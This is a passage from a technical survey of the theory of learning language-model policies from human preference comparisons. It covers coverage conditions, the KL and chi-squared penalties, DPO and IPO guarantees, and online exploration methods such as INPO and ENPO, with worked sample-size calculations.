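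The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let V(π) be a policy's payoff against its most damaging opponent under the true preferences, and let W(π) be its payoff when the model is also the most damaging plausible one. W never exceeds V if the true model is plausible. The chosen policy π̂ maximises W, so

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − W(π*),

where π* is the regularised Nash policy. Suppose the opponent π' and the model q produce the value W(π*). Against π' the KL terms are the same under both models and cancel, which leaves

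V(π*) − W(π*) ≤ p(π* ≻ π') − q(π* ≻ π').

The error on the policy that the algorithm chose has dropped out. What remains is the error when π* meets some opponent, which is why the data need unilateral coverage. Both p and q are close to p̂ on the recorded pairs, and C limits how much worse they can be here. Ye and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

suboptimality ≤ 4√(2 log(|P|/δ)) · √(C/n).

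For C = 10, log(|P|/δ) = 23 and a gap of 0.05, this requires n = 32 × 23 × 10/0.05², or about 2.9 million comparisons. Halving the gap quadruples the number. The algorithm is also impractical as written, since step 3 searches over all policies, opponents and plausible models at once. The paper's experiments test an online method instead.

### Coverage for language models

Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets have a small C. They cite an RLHF training run in which the average ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion, and the divergence of 456 between the two Gemma models mentioned earlier. By Jensen's inequality, the average of π(y)/μ(y) under π is at least exp(KL(π‖μ)), so a divergence of 456 would make that average at least 10^198. Even C = e^25 would raise the required number of comparisons from 2.9 million to about 2 × 10^16.

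This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a probability ratio gives only an upper limit on the C in their theorem, which depends on how much the candidate models can disagree. If every candidate treats two paraphrases alike, a judgement of one also gives information about the other, even if the second would almost never appear in the dataset. The ratios rule out a useful guarantee that treats each response separately, but a preference model that generalises well could need far less data.

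The penalty also limits how far the solution can move from the reference policy. For the regularised Nash policy, the earlier bound of e^(1/τ) on π(y)/π_ref(y) means the ratio can reach e^25 only if τ is 0.04 or less.

### Why covering the equilibrium policy is not enough

When preferences come from a reward, a suitable algorithm can learn from data with only single-policy coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can do this for general preferences without a penalty, even with only two candidate models.

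The proof uses four responses, a, b, c and d, and a dataset that never contains d. Responses a, b and c all tie with one another. The candidate models differ only in how often each of these three beats d.

| Response | Beats d under model 1 | Beats d under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0% |
| b | 0% | 50% |
| c | 100% | 0% |

Under model 1, a ties with every response, so always giving a is an equilibrium. The same is true of b under model 2. Both responses can be common in the data, so single-policy coverage holds. But the verdicts have the same distribution under both models, so no amount of data can distinguish the models.

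Mixing responses doesn't solve the problem. Under model 1, a rival that always gives d beats the policy π by a margin of ½[π(b) − π(c)] above 50%, and one that always gives c has a margin of ½π(d). Under model 2, a rival that always gives d has a margin of ½[π(a) + π(c)]. The larger of the two margins under model 1 is at least their average, so adding it to the margin under model 2 gives at least

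¼[π(b) − π(c) + π(d)] + ½[π(a) + π(c)] = ¼[1 + π(a)] ≥ ¼.

So under at least one model, some rival wins at least 62.5% of the time. The published theorem has a smaller constant. The failure comes from the data, so a better algorithm can't fix it.

The theorem applies to the game without a KL penalty. In the construction, the data come from π_ref, which never produces d, so a KL penalty towards π_ref would exclude d and leave only the other three responses, which tie. The problem returns if π_ref can produce d but the dataset never includes it, which can happen when the comparisons come from another model.

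Huang and colleagues also show that, in the unpenalised game, a self-play version of their method has an error of order 1/√n if every policy has a near-best reply that the data cover well. This requirement is weaker than unilateral coverage, although a developer can't easily check it.

### How the penalty speeds up learning

The pessimistic proof bounds the suboptimality by an error in preference probabilities, which usually shrinks like 1/√n. But near the optimum of a penalised objective, the loss depends on the square of the error.

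When raters are evenly split between two responses and the reference policy is uniform, an error of e in the estimated preference probability shifts the learned policy's log-odds by e/τ. The policy's suboptimality is then τ KL(π̂‖π*), or about e²/(8τ). At τ = 0.1, an error of 0.05 gives a suboptimality of about 0.003, and halving the error cuts that to a quarter. With n verdicts, e² averages 1/(4n), so the expected suboptimality is about 1/(32τn).

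Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove that this works for regularised games in general. Their algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the estimated game, with no allowance for uncertainty. Under unilateral coverage, the duality gap is at most of order

(1/τ + 1/τ³) C log(|P|/δ)/n.

The proof is easiest to follow in the preference game, where both players share a policy. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the estimated game, and let b be the best response to π̂ under the true preferences.

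The first step writes the suboptimality as KL divergences. A player who uses π* instead of b against π̂ loses τ KL(π*‖b), and a player who uses π̂ instead of π* against π* loses τ KL(π̂‖π*). Because the payoffs always add up to 1,

suboptimality of π̂ = τ KL(π*‖b) + τ KL(π̂‖π*).

The second step shows that a small change in the opponent changes the best response only slightly. Both π* and b are proportional to π_ref times the exponential of a win rate divided by τ, where the win rate is against π* for π* and against π̂ for b. If D is the sum of the absolute differences between π̂ and π*, these win rates differ by at most D/2, so the exponents differ by at most D/(2τ). The KL divergence between two such policies is at most half the square of the largest difference in their exponents, so τ KL(π*‖b) ≤ D²/(8τ).

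The third step bounds D. Write d(y) = π̂(y) − π*(y). Substituting the fixed-point equations of the two equilibria gives

τ KL(π̂‖π*) + τ KL(π*‖π̂) = Σ_y d(y)[p̂(y ≻ π̂) − p(y ≻ π*)].

Now split p̂(y ≻ π̂) into p̂(y ≻ π*) and Σ_y' p̂(y ≻ y')d(y'). The second part contributes Σ_y Σ_y' d(y)d(y')p̂(y ≻ y'), which is zero. Swapping y and y' turns p̂ into 1 − p̂, so the sum equals half of (Σ_y d(y))², and the differences d(y) add up to zero. This is the skew symmetry of the game. It leaves

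Σ_y d(y)[p̂(y ≻ π*) − p(y ≻ π*)] ≤ D·E,

where E is the largest error in any response's estimated win rate against π*. Errors on comparisons between two policies that are both far from π* have disappeared, so unilateral coverage is enough.

Pinsker's inequality says that each KL divergence is at least D²/2. Therefore τD² ≤ D·E, which means D ≤ E/τ, and the two terms from the first step add up to at most

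E²/τ + E²/(8τ³).

With least squares, E² shrinks like 1/n when the data have unilateral coverage. Zhang and colleagues multiply E² by 2/τ + 10/τ³ because they allow any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1.

Their paper also replaces the exact solution of the estimated game with T rounds of self-play, which adds an error of order 1/(τ√T). With the constants in the proof, reducing that error to 0.05 at τ = 0.1 takes about 23 million updates. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues proved exponential convergence for the same kind of update, which would reduce the number to about 1,300. Once the preference model is fitted, these updates need no further human judgments.

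### Covering only the reference policy

Wu and colleagues also solve the estimated game without pessimism. They describe their requirement as single-policy coverage, but the policy that the data must cover is the reference, not the equilibrium. To reach a suboptimality of ε, their theorem for general preferences asks for

n ≥ (8/τ)[e^(2/τ) + (4/τ²)e^(8/τ)] C log(|P|/δ)/ε.

Here C compares the reference policy with the data and equals 1 if the reference generated both responses. (The formal definition uses the responses' observed frequencies in the dataset, which would make C infinite for nearly any language model. The proof sketch instead uses the distribution that generated the data.)

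The data need only cover the reference, because every possible solution stays within a factor of e^(1/τ) of it and is therefore also covered to some extent. The resulting bound includes the factor e^(8/τ), which is about 5.5 × 10^34 at τ = 0.1. This bound is probably very loose, since the calculation with two responses produced no exponential factor.

### Reconciling the theorems

These results appear to conflict mainly because they use different benchmarks and definitions of coverage.

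| Result | Game | What the data must cover | Error | Explicit dependence on τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Regularised | Equilibrium policy against any opponent | 1/√n | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Regularised | Equilibrium policy against any opponent | 1/n | 1/τ + 1/τ³ |
| Wu and colleagues | Regularised | Reference policy | 1/n | e^(8/τ)/τ³ |
| Huang and colleagues, impossibility | No penalty | Equilibrium policy only | Does not vanish | None |

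A faster rate doesn't always mean fewer comparisons. The next table gives the number needed to reach a suboptimality of 0.05 when log(|P|/δ) = 23 and C = 10. The numbers for the bounds based on E use an assumed average squared error on the data of log(|P|/δ)/n, which is also the error the pessimistic algorithm allows.

| Bound | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 2.9 million | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |
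| Zhang and colleagues, published multiplier | 55,000 | 46 million | 46 billion |
| The same proof with the preference-game multiplier | 5,200 | 620,000 | 580 million |
| Wu and colleagues | 440 million | 10^43 | over 10^358 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each paper defines C differently. The first row also depends on τ through C. As the penalty weakens, the equilibrium moves away from the reference, and C will usually grow if the reference supplied the data. Still, the table shows that the 1/n rate helps most when the penalty is fairly strong or the target gap is very small, while at τ = 0.01 the slower rate gives a smaller number of comparisons.

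### When the Bradley–Terry model holds

Under the BT model, comparisons of A with B and of A with C also determine how often B beats C. An algorithm can therefore infer the missing comparison, which no algorithm can do for general preferences, and single-policy coverage can be enough.

DPO doesn't achieve this. Huang and colleagues explain that DPO and ordinary RLHF treat the fitted reward as correct, so their guarantees depend on how well the data cover every policy they might choose. The paper's example, described here for 1,000 comparisons, has four responses. A decent response with reward ½ makes up half the data, and a poor one with reward 0 makes up nearly all the rest. The other two responses each have a 1-in-2,000 chance of appearing. Under one candidate reward function, the first of these has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, and under the other candidate the values are swapped.

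In about 14% of datasets, neither rare response appears. Both candidates then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO at τ = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.02, whereas always giving the decent response would earn 0.5. Every response in the data becomes less likely, which may help explain why DPO often lowers the probabilities of both winners and losers.

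Raising τ to about 0.145 increases DPO's average reward in this bad case to 0.47, so the example at this size also shows the importance of tuning τ. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no τ works well. They also show that adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO, a popular remedy, doesn't restore the guarantee for realistic policy classes.

Their solution is to add a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared divergence is

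χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ_y [π(y) − π_ref(y)]²/π_ref(y).

Suppose the reference policy supplies the data and the fitted reward differences have an average squared error of s². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error when evaluating π is at most about s√C, where C = Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y). C is larger when the data cover π poorly, and it equals 1 + 2χ²(π‖π_ref), so the χ² penalty increases with C. Subtracting τC/2 for the penalty from the error bound leaves s√C − τC/2, which is at most s²/(2τ) however far π moves from π_ref. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a limit, because C can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

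Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) uses this penalty together with the KL penalty. In the DPO loss, it replaces each log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), and it clips extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response is more than 1 + R/τ times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, that limit is 11, compared with 22,000 for the KL penalty alone. In the four-response example, χPO at τ = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 0.5% of the time, even with the wrong reward, and earns 0.497 on average.

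With a suitable τ, the reward that χPO loses relative to any chosen policy is at most of order

V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where C is that policy's own coverage coefficient, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the reward differences that those policies imply. The factor e^(2R) reflects the BT model itself. When one response nearly always wins, a large change in the reward gap barely changes the verdicts, so the gap is hard to estimate.

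Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. At τ = 0.05, the win rates against a baseline after one pass through the data were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they had fallen to 48.0% and 38.0%. At τ = 0.005, the win rates after four passes were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. The same τ gives χPO a stronger total penalty, so these figures exaggerate the difference between the methods when each is well tuned. They still show that χPO is less harmed by a badly chosen τ or too much training.

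Wu and colleagues report that earlier work on the KL-regularised BT objective combined pessimism with single-policy coverage and needed only on the order of 1/ε comparisons. Their own BT theorem gives the same order with plain estimates, but it again requires coverage of the reference and contains a factor of e^(2/τ). At τ = 0.1, with the values used in the table, it requires about 4 × 10^14 comparisons.

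χPO's guarantee assumes that π_ref generated the data, an assumption that can be hard to meet in practice. Barla, Nevali and colleagues point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) that UltraFeedback contains answers from proprietary models whose probabilities a developer can't compute. Their method, PEPO, splits the dataset into parts, trains a slightly modified DPO policy on each and favours responses on which the policies agree. Apart from a correction factor, the combined policy gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the minima are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to (0.75, 0.125, 0.125).

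Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage under the BT model when each response has its own adjustable probability. Exact sampling draws a response from one ensemble member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it is slower when the members disagree. PEPO improved on DPO for several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

### Whether the IPO loss has a guarantee

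The theorems for general preferences cover algorithms that first fit a preference model, whereas IPO trains the policy directly on the preference labels. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses IPO alongside DPO and SLiC, and relates the quality of the policy to the loss, the coverage of the data and the policy that normalises the log-likelihoods, which is π_ref in IPO.

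The derivation of the IPO loss gives an explicit guarantee under favourable conditions. Suppose π_ref generates both responses independently, the candidate policies include the IPO optimum, and every candidate keeps the gap h between −1/τ and 1/τ. Let h* be the gap at the optimum. The symmetry argument behind the loss implies that a policy's expected loss exceeds the minimum by exactly E[(h − h*)²], even when preferences are cyclic. For the trained policy, standard least-squares results bound this excess at order log(|Π|/δ)/(τ²n).

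The remaining step converts the error in h into a loss in the IPO objective, which is τ times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the optimum. That divergence is at most ¼e^(1/τ) E[(h − h*)²], because neither policy, nor any geometric mixture of them, makes a response more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as π_ref does. The loss in the objective is therefore at most of order

e^(1/τ) log(|Π|/δ)/(τn).

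So IPO can have a finite-sample guarantee of order 1/n, but the exponential factor makes it weak at small τ. For τ = 0.1, a logarithm of 23 and a gap of 0.05, the guarantee requires roughly 100 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. It also applies only to performance against responses from π_ref.

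## How many comparisons online learning needs

A fixed dataset may lack the comparisons that would reveal a policy's weaknesses, but a developer who can keep asking for preference judgements can collect them. Guarantees for online learning therefore depend less on what the data cover and more on how the learner chooses its comparisons.

### Regret and the number of comparisons

In each round of the online protocol, the learner receives a prompt, chooses two policies, samples a response from each, gets one verdict and updates. The first policy is the one the developer would deploy, while the second only has to produce useful comparisons.

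The regularised regret after T rounds adds up the suboptimality of the first policies:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [½ − min_π' J(π_t, π')].

Dividing the regret by T gives the average suboptimality. A developer who mixes the T policies, picking one at random for each response, does at least as well as this average, because the payoff is concave in a player's own policy. If the regret is 10√T, reaching an average of 0.05 takes 40,000 comparisons and reaching 0.025 takes 160,000. If it is 10 log T, the same targets take about 1,460 and 3,230. The number of comparisons needed to reach an average of ε is proportional to 1/ε² for √T regret and roughly proportional to 1/ε for log T regret.

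### The eluder dimension

Most of these bounds contain the eluder dimension d, which limits how often a learner that has fitted all earlier comparisons can still predict a new one poorly. For any two candidate preference models, we divide their squared disagreement on the new comparison by λ plus the sum of their squared disagreements on past comparisons, where λ is a small positive constant. The comparison's uncertainty is the largest such ratio over all pairs of models, capped at 1. The eluder dimension is the sum of these uncertainties over T rounds, for the sequence of comparisons that makes the sum largest.

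Suppose there are three responses, each pair has its own unrelated preference probability, and λ = 1. The nth comparison of a pair contributes 1/n to the dimension d, so 3,000 comparisons split evenly among the three pairs give d = 3(1 + ½ + … + 1/1,000), or about 22. With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, and the dimension is far larger. It stays manageable for a language model only if the candidate models generalise from one response to another. Since d grows like log T in this example, a bound of d log T grows like (log T)².

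### A second policy that looks for uncertainty

The online algorithm of Ye and colleagues collects m comparisons in each of T rounds.

1. Fit a preference model p̂ to all the verdicts so far.
2. Compute the regularised Nash policy for p̂. This is the main policy.
3. Choose a second policy, which they call the enhancer, to maximise the uncertainty about how the main policy would fare against it.
4. Collect m comparisons between the two.

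The squared uncertainties add up to at most d over all the rounds. If T is at least 2d, some round must have a squared uncertainty of ½ or less. The enhancer was the most uncertain opponent available in that round, so the verdicts already pin down the main policy's result against every other opponent, including the most damaging one. With enough comparisons per round, its suboptimality is at most ε. The total number required is

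Tm = 18T² log(2T|P|/δ)/ε².

For d = 5, T = 10, log(|P|/δ) = 23 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 19 million comparisons. It does not explicitly depend on τ.

Strictly, this result guarantees one good policy among the T but does not bound the losses in the other rounds. It therefore does not imply √T regret, although Wu and colleagues read it that way. A developer could explore for N comparisons, lose a constant amount on each, and then reuse the good policy with a loss of order 1/√N per round. The best N is proportional to T^(2/3), and so is the resulting regret.

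Finding the most uncertain policy is impractical for a neural network, so Ye and colleagues use a substitute in their experiments. They train the main policy with online IPO on the fitted preference model. For the second response, they sample four answers from the main policy and keep the winner of a small tournament. This favours strong answers over uncertain ones, so the theorem doesn't cover it. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and ran three rounds on 60,000 prompts. The final model won 17.7% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. The gain is evidence for collecting fresh comparisons, but the experiments didn't test whether seeking uncertainty helps.

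### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues remove the search for uncertainty. Their learner samples one response from the regularised Nash policy of its current estimate and the other from π_ref, records which is preferred, refits the model and repeats.

In ordinary decision problems, such a greedy learner can get stuck, because one unlucky result may lead it to abandon the best option and never test it again. The KL penalty prevents this by keeping every candidate equilibrium, and the most damaging opponent, within a factor of e^(1/τ) of π_ref. The learner therefore keeps sampling, at some minimum rate, every comparison that its regret depends on.

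As in the offline results, the penalty also makes the loss depend on the square of the error. Let e_t be the error in the relevant preference probabilities in round t. Under the usual assumption that the true model is among the candidates, the sum of e_t² is at most of order d log(|P|T/δ). Without a penalty, the loss in a round is proportional to e_t, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_t e_t ≤ √(T Σ_t e_t²),

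which grows like √T. With the penalty, the sum of squares bounds the regret directly. The theorem states a regret of order

e^(1/τ) d log(|P|T/δ).

The exponential factor in the proof is much larger than the one in the theorem. Its leading term is (16/τ³)e^(9/τ), which is about 130,000 at τ = 1 and 2 × 10^43 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1, the untrained reference policy already has a suboptimality of at most 1/8. Even then, with d = 5 and log(|P|/δ) = 23, the bound falls below 1/8 only after about 220 million comparisons.

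Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence is necessary. A small example suggests that some of it is. Suppose A always beats B, π_ref gives A with probability e^(−1/(4τ)), and the learner must choose between the true model and one in which A always loses. At τ = 0.02, the reference gives A fewer than four times in a million, yet the regularised Nash policy gives it almost every time. Both models fit equally well until the learner sees A compared with B. If it settles on the wrong one, it waits about 270,000 rounds for A to appear and loses about ¼ in each. An enhancer would propose A in the first round, because the two models differ only in their predictions about A.

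The simulations don't test this kind of difficulty. Wu and colleagues used six responses with five features each and repeated every run five times. At τ = 1, greedy sampling converged at about the same rate as methods that use tournaments or exploration bonuses, though its cumulative regret was slightly higher. It also converged at τ = 0.5 and 0.33. But the random numbers that define the general preferences are all positive and largely average out. A rough calculation puts a typical preference probability within 2 percentage points of 50%, so the equilibrium at τ = 1 barely differs from the reference policy and there is little to learn.

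### Fast rates from other penalties

The bounded ratio to π_ref is a special property of the KL penalty, which raises the question of whether fast learning is too. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that it isn't. They describe each response, given the prompt, by a vector φ of k known features and assume that

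p(y ≻ y') = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')).

The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Swapping the two responses therefore reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the two preference probabilities add up to 1.

With two features, the log-odds are c[φ₁(y)φ₂(y') − φ₂(y)φ₁(y')] for some constant c. If every response y has features (r(y), 1) times a shared constant, this is a multiple of r(y) − r(y'), which is the BT model. If the features of three responses are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the preferences form a cycle, and c = 0.80 reproduces the tides table exactly. The model can thus represent both rewards and cycles, but its features must capture everything raters care about.

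The main result bounds the suboptimality by the square of the estimation error. With the KL penalty, a version of the argument works for any preferences. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the estimated game, X its suboptimality, and b the best response to π̂ under the true preferences. Let D be the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that π̂ and b assign to each response, and let E be the largest error in the estimated win rate of π̂ against any single response.

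In the estimated game, π̂ scores at least ½ against every opponent. The KL terms are the same in both games, so

X ≤ p̂(π̂ ≻ b) − p(π̂ ≻ b).

Both models agree that π̂ beats itself half the time. The right-hand side would therefore be zero if b equalled π̂, and in general it is at most D·E. The penalty supplies the other half of the argument. Against itself, π̂ scores τ KL(π̂‖b) less than b does, and this shortfall is exactly X. By Pinsker's inequality, X ≥ τD²/2, so D ≤ √(2X/τ). Combining the two gives X ≤ E√(2X/τ), or

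X ≤ 2E²/τ.

Only the Pinsker step uses the KL divergence. The argument therefore also works for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one under which a departure from the best response lowers the regularised objective by at least a constant times D². Lee and colleagues list the chi-squared divergence and several kinds of entropy as examples.

This bound has a single factor of 1/τ, while the offline bound in *Beyond Pessimism* also had 1/τ³. The difference comes from the comparisons each proof uses. Here E concerns the learner's own policy π̂, which an online learner can sample from. An offline learner doesn't know π̂ until after collecting the data, so the offline proof must use errors against the true equilibrium and then account for the distance between that equilibrium and π̂.

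### The feature-coverage assumption

To turn the squared-error bound into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues assume the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ must be at least C_min > 0. Because no feature vector is longer than 1, C_min can't exceed 1/k.

Their greedy learner takes its second response from this exploration policy instead of π_ref. Ignoring constants, its regret is at most the smaller of

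k⁴(log T)²/(τ C_min) and k²√(T/C_min) log T.

There is no exponential factor because the assumption already ensures that the sampler finds rare but important responses. In the example with A and B, this would require a sampler that already produces A reasonably often. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can approximate such a sampler by using several language models or varying the sampling temperature. These methods produce more varied responses but are not guaranteed to cover every direction that matters.

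A second algorithm, explore-then-commit, uses the exploration policy for both responses in the first T₀ rounds, fits the model once and then keeps its equilibrium policy. The later losses are of order 1/(τT₀) per round, so the total is roughly T₀ + T/(τT₀). This is smallest when T₀ is about √(T/τ), which explains the order of the first bound below. If Θ has rank at most 2r, the regret is at most of order

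√(rT log k/τ)/C_min² or (rT² log k)^(1/3)/C_min^(4/3),

depending on the choice of T₀. The second bound doesn't use the penalty and holds for any τ.

A logarithmic bound can be worse than a √T bound for any realistic amount of data. With k = 10, r = 1, C_min = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the (log T)² bound for greedy sampling falls below the √T bound for explore-then-commit only after trillions of comparisons. This calculation ignores constants, but the conclusion would change only if the k⁴ factor were much smaller.

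### Methods that update the policy directly

The theorems so far assume that the learner can compute the exact equilibrium of every fitted model, which can be difficult. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues found the equilibrium by repeatedly substituting the policy into its own fixed-point equation, a procedure that can oscillate when preferences are cyclic and τ is small. INPO, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, needs neither a preference model nor a solver, but such a method may not explore enough.

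In the worst case it doesn't, as Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove. They construct a problem in which INPO, with n comparisons per round, keeps a duality gap above a fixed constant for T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4τ)).

At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this result covers nearly a billion comparisons. At τ = 0.1, the right-hand side is below 1, so the result covers none. As in the example with A and B, the problem arises because INPO draws both responses from its current policy.

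Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), adds a term that raises the probability of the policy's own recent samples, which keeps each update small. It also trains an explorer to find responses on which the current policy and some alternative still disagree, relative to their disagreement on the pairs collected so far. With both changes, the regret grows like √T, without an exponential factor in 1/τ.

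T counts rounds, and later rounds need many more comparisons. In round t, the algorithm estimates the win rate of every response in its growing dataset using t new verdicts for each, which takes about t³ comparisons. The total after T rounds is N ≈ T⁴/4 comparisons, so the average error falls only as N^(−1/8). Halving the error takes 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch sizes, so a better analysis may reduce the number needed.

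A second version, BENPO, brings back the preference model and the exact solver. Its explorer picks the most uncertain response for each prompt. The sum of its duality gaps is at most of order

d log(|P|T/δ)/τ.

This combines logarithmic growth with a linear dependence on 1/τ, and requires no exploration policy given in advance. (The paper also attributes an exponential factor to Lee and colleagues, but their theorem has the coverage constant instead.)

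For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the explorer with an approximation that needs less computation, and call the resulting method DENPO. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with three runs per setting. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and win rates on Arena-Hard. The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

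| Step size relative to default | τ | AlpacaEval 2: INPO | AlpacaEval 2: DENPO | Arena-Hard: INPO | Arena-Hard: DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 0.000625 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

DENPO's best setting beats INPO's best by 2 to 4 points. INPO did best with the smallest step tested, so an even smaller one might have narrowed the gap. With large steps, INPO ended up worse than the starting model. This looks more like instability than poor exploration, because a policy that only fails to find better answers should stay about as good as it was. The stabilising term may therefore explain much of DENPO's advantage. The experiment also doesn't test cyclic preferences, because a scalar reward model supplied the preferences.

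At INPO's default setting of τ = 0.0025, the e^(1/(4τ)) in the lower bound is about 10^43, yet INPO improved substantially within three rounds. A capable starting model already produces many good answers, so training it is much easier than the worst case.

### Which practical methods the theorems describe

None of the positive theorems describes a standard training recipe exactly. The closest matches are as follows.

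| Result | What the theorem assumes | Closest practical method |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Exact equilibrium and the most uncertain opponent | Refit a preference model each round, run online IPO, compare with a tournament winner |
| Wu and colleagues | Exact equilibrium | The same, with the second response from π_ref |
| Lee and colleagues | Exact equilibrium, known features and an exploration policy | The same, with the second response from a varied set of models |
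| Nan and colleagues, lower bound | Exact minimisation of the INPO loss | INPO |
| Nan and colleagues, ENPO | Exact minimisation of the policy loss and an exact explorer | DENPO |

The table excludes online IPO and Nash-MD when they use a fixed preference model. In that case they generate new responses but gather no new human judgements, so the number of comparisons used to train that model limits them as it would limit offline training.

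### The price of plain win rates

The fast rates measure performance with the KL terms included. A developer who cares about the plain win rate has to add the effect of the penalty. If a policy has regularised suboptimality X, then its win rate against a rival whose KL divergence from π_ref is K is at least

½ − X − τK.

Suppose X = a/(τn) after n comparisons, where a collects the other factors. The total shortfall a/(τn) + τK is smallest at τ = √(a/(Kn)), where it equals

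2√(aK/n).

The 1/n rate has become 1/√n. With a = 200, K = 5 and τ = 0.1, 40,000 comparisons reduce X to 0.05, but the penalty term is 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing. To reduce the sum of the two to 0.05, the developer needs τ = 0.005 and 1.6 million comparisons.

This calculation depends on the factor of 1/τ, which differs between the theorems. The next table repeats the calculation for each theorem, treating K and the other quantities as constants and ignoring logarithms except where they set the rate.

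| Result | Regularised error | Error in plain win rate with the best τ |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Wu and colleagues | e^(9/τ)/(τ³n) | 1/log n |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy | 1/(τn) | 1/√n |
| Lee and colleagues, explore-then-commit | 1/√(τn) | 1/n^(1/3) |
| Nan and colleagues, BENPO | 1/(τn) | 1/√n |
| Nan and colleagues, ENPO | 1/(τ²n^(1/8)) | 1/n^(1/24) |

For greedy sampling without feature coverage, τ can fall only about as fast as 1/log n before the exponential factor outgrows the gain from more data. Its guarantee for plain win rates is therefore the weakest in the table in the long run, although its regularised rate looks as good as any. The slower result of Ye and colleagues does not weaken when converted to plain win rates, because it doesn't get worse as τ shrinks.

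The fast rates are still useful to a developer who wants the penalty for its own sake, for example because the raters are unreliable far from the reference policy. The regularised game is then the real objective, and the developer has no reason to shrink τ as the data grow.

### What a reward assumption saves

Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling achieves logarithmic regret under both the BT model and general preferences, so assuming BT doesn't improve the rate. They cite earlier work that reached the same order under BT by adding exploration bonuses. Assuming BT does make the other factors in the regret bound smaller. In their proofs, the multiplier at τ = 1 is about 80 for BT and 130,000 for general preferences. Some of that difference may reflect loose analysis, since the general proof also has to track errors through the opponent's best response.

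The number of unknowns is a more certain difference between the two approaches. For a hundred unrelated responses, a reward model has 99 unknown relative rewards, while a general preference model has 4,950 unknown pairwise probabilities. Likewise, a reward that is linear in k features has k coefficients, while the bilinear model has k(k − 1)/2.

The saving is largest for methods that train the policy directly. XPO, an exploratory form of DPO that Nan and colleagues use as a baseline, pairs each new response with one from π_ref and adds a term that lowers the probability of the reference's responses, which pushes the policy to try others. XPO can reuse all its earlier data with one new comparison per round, while ENPO needs about t³ new comparisons in round t. A fixed second sampler is enough under BT because the reward doesn't depend on the opponent. In the game, each policy update can change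 which opponent is most damaging, and therefore which comparisons the learner needs.
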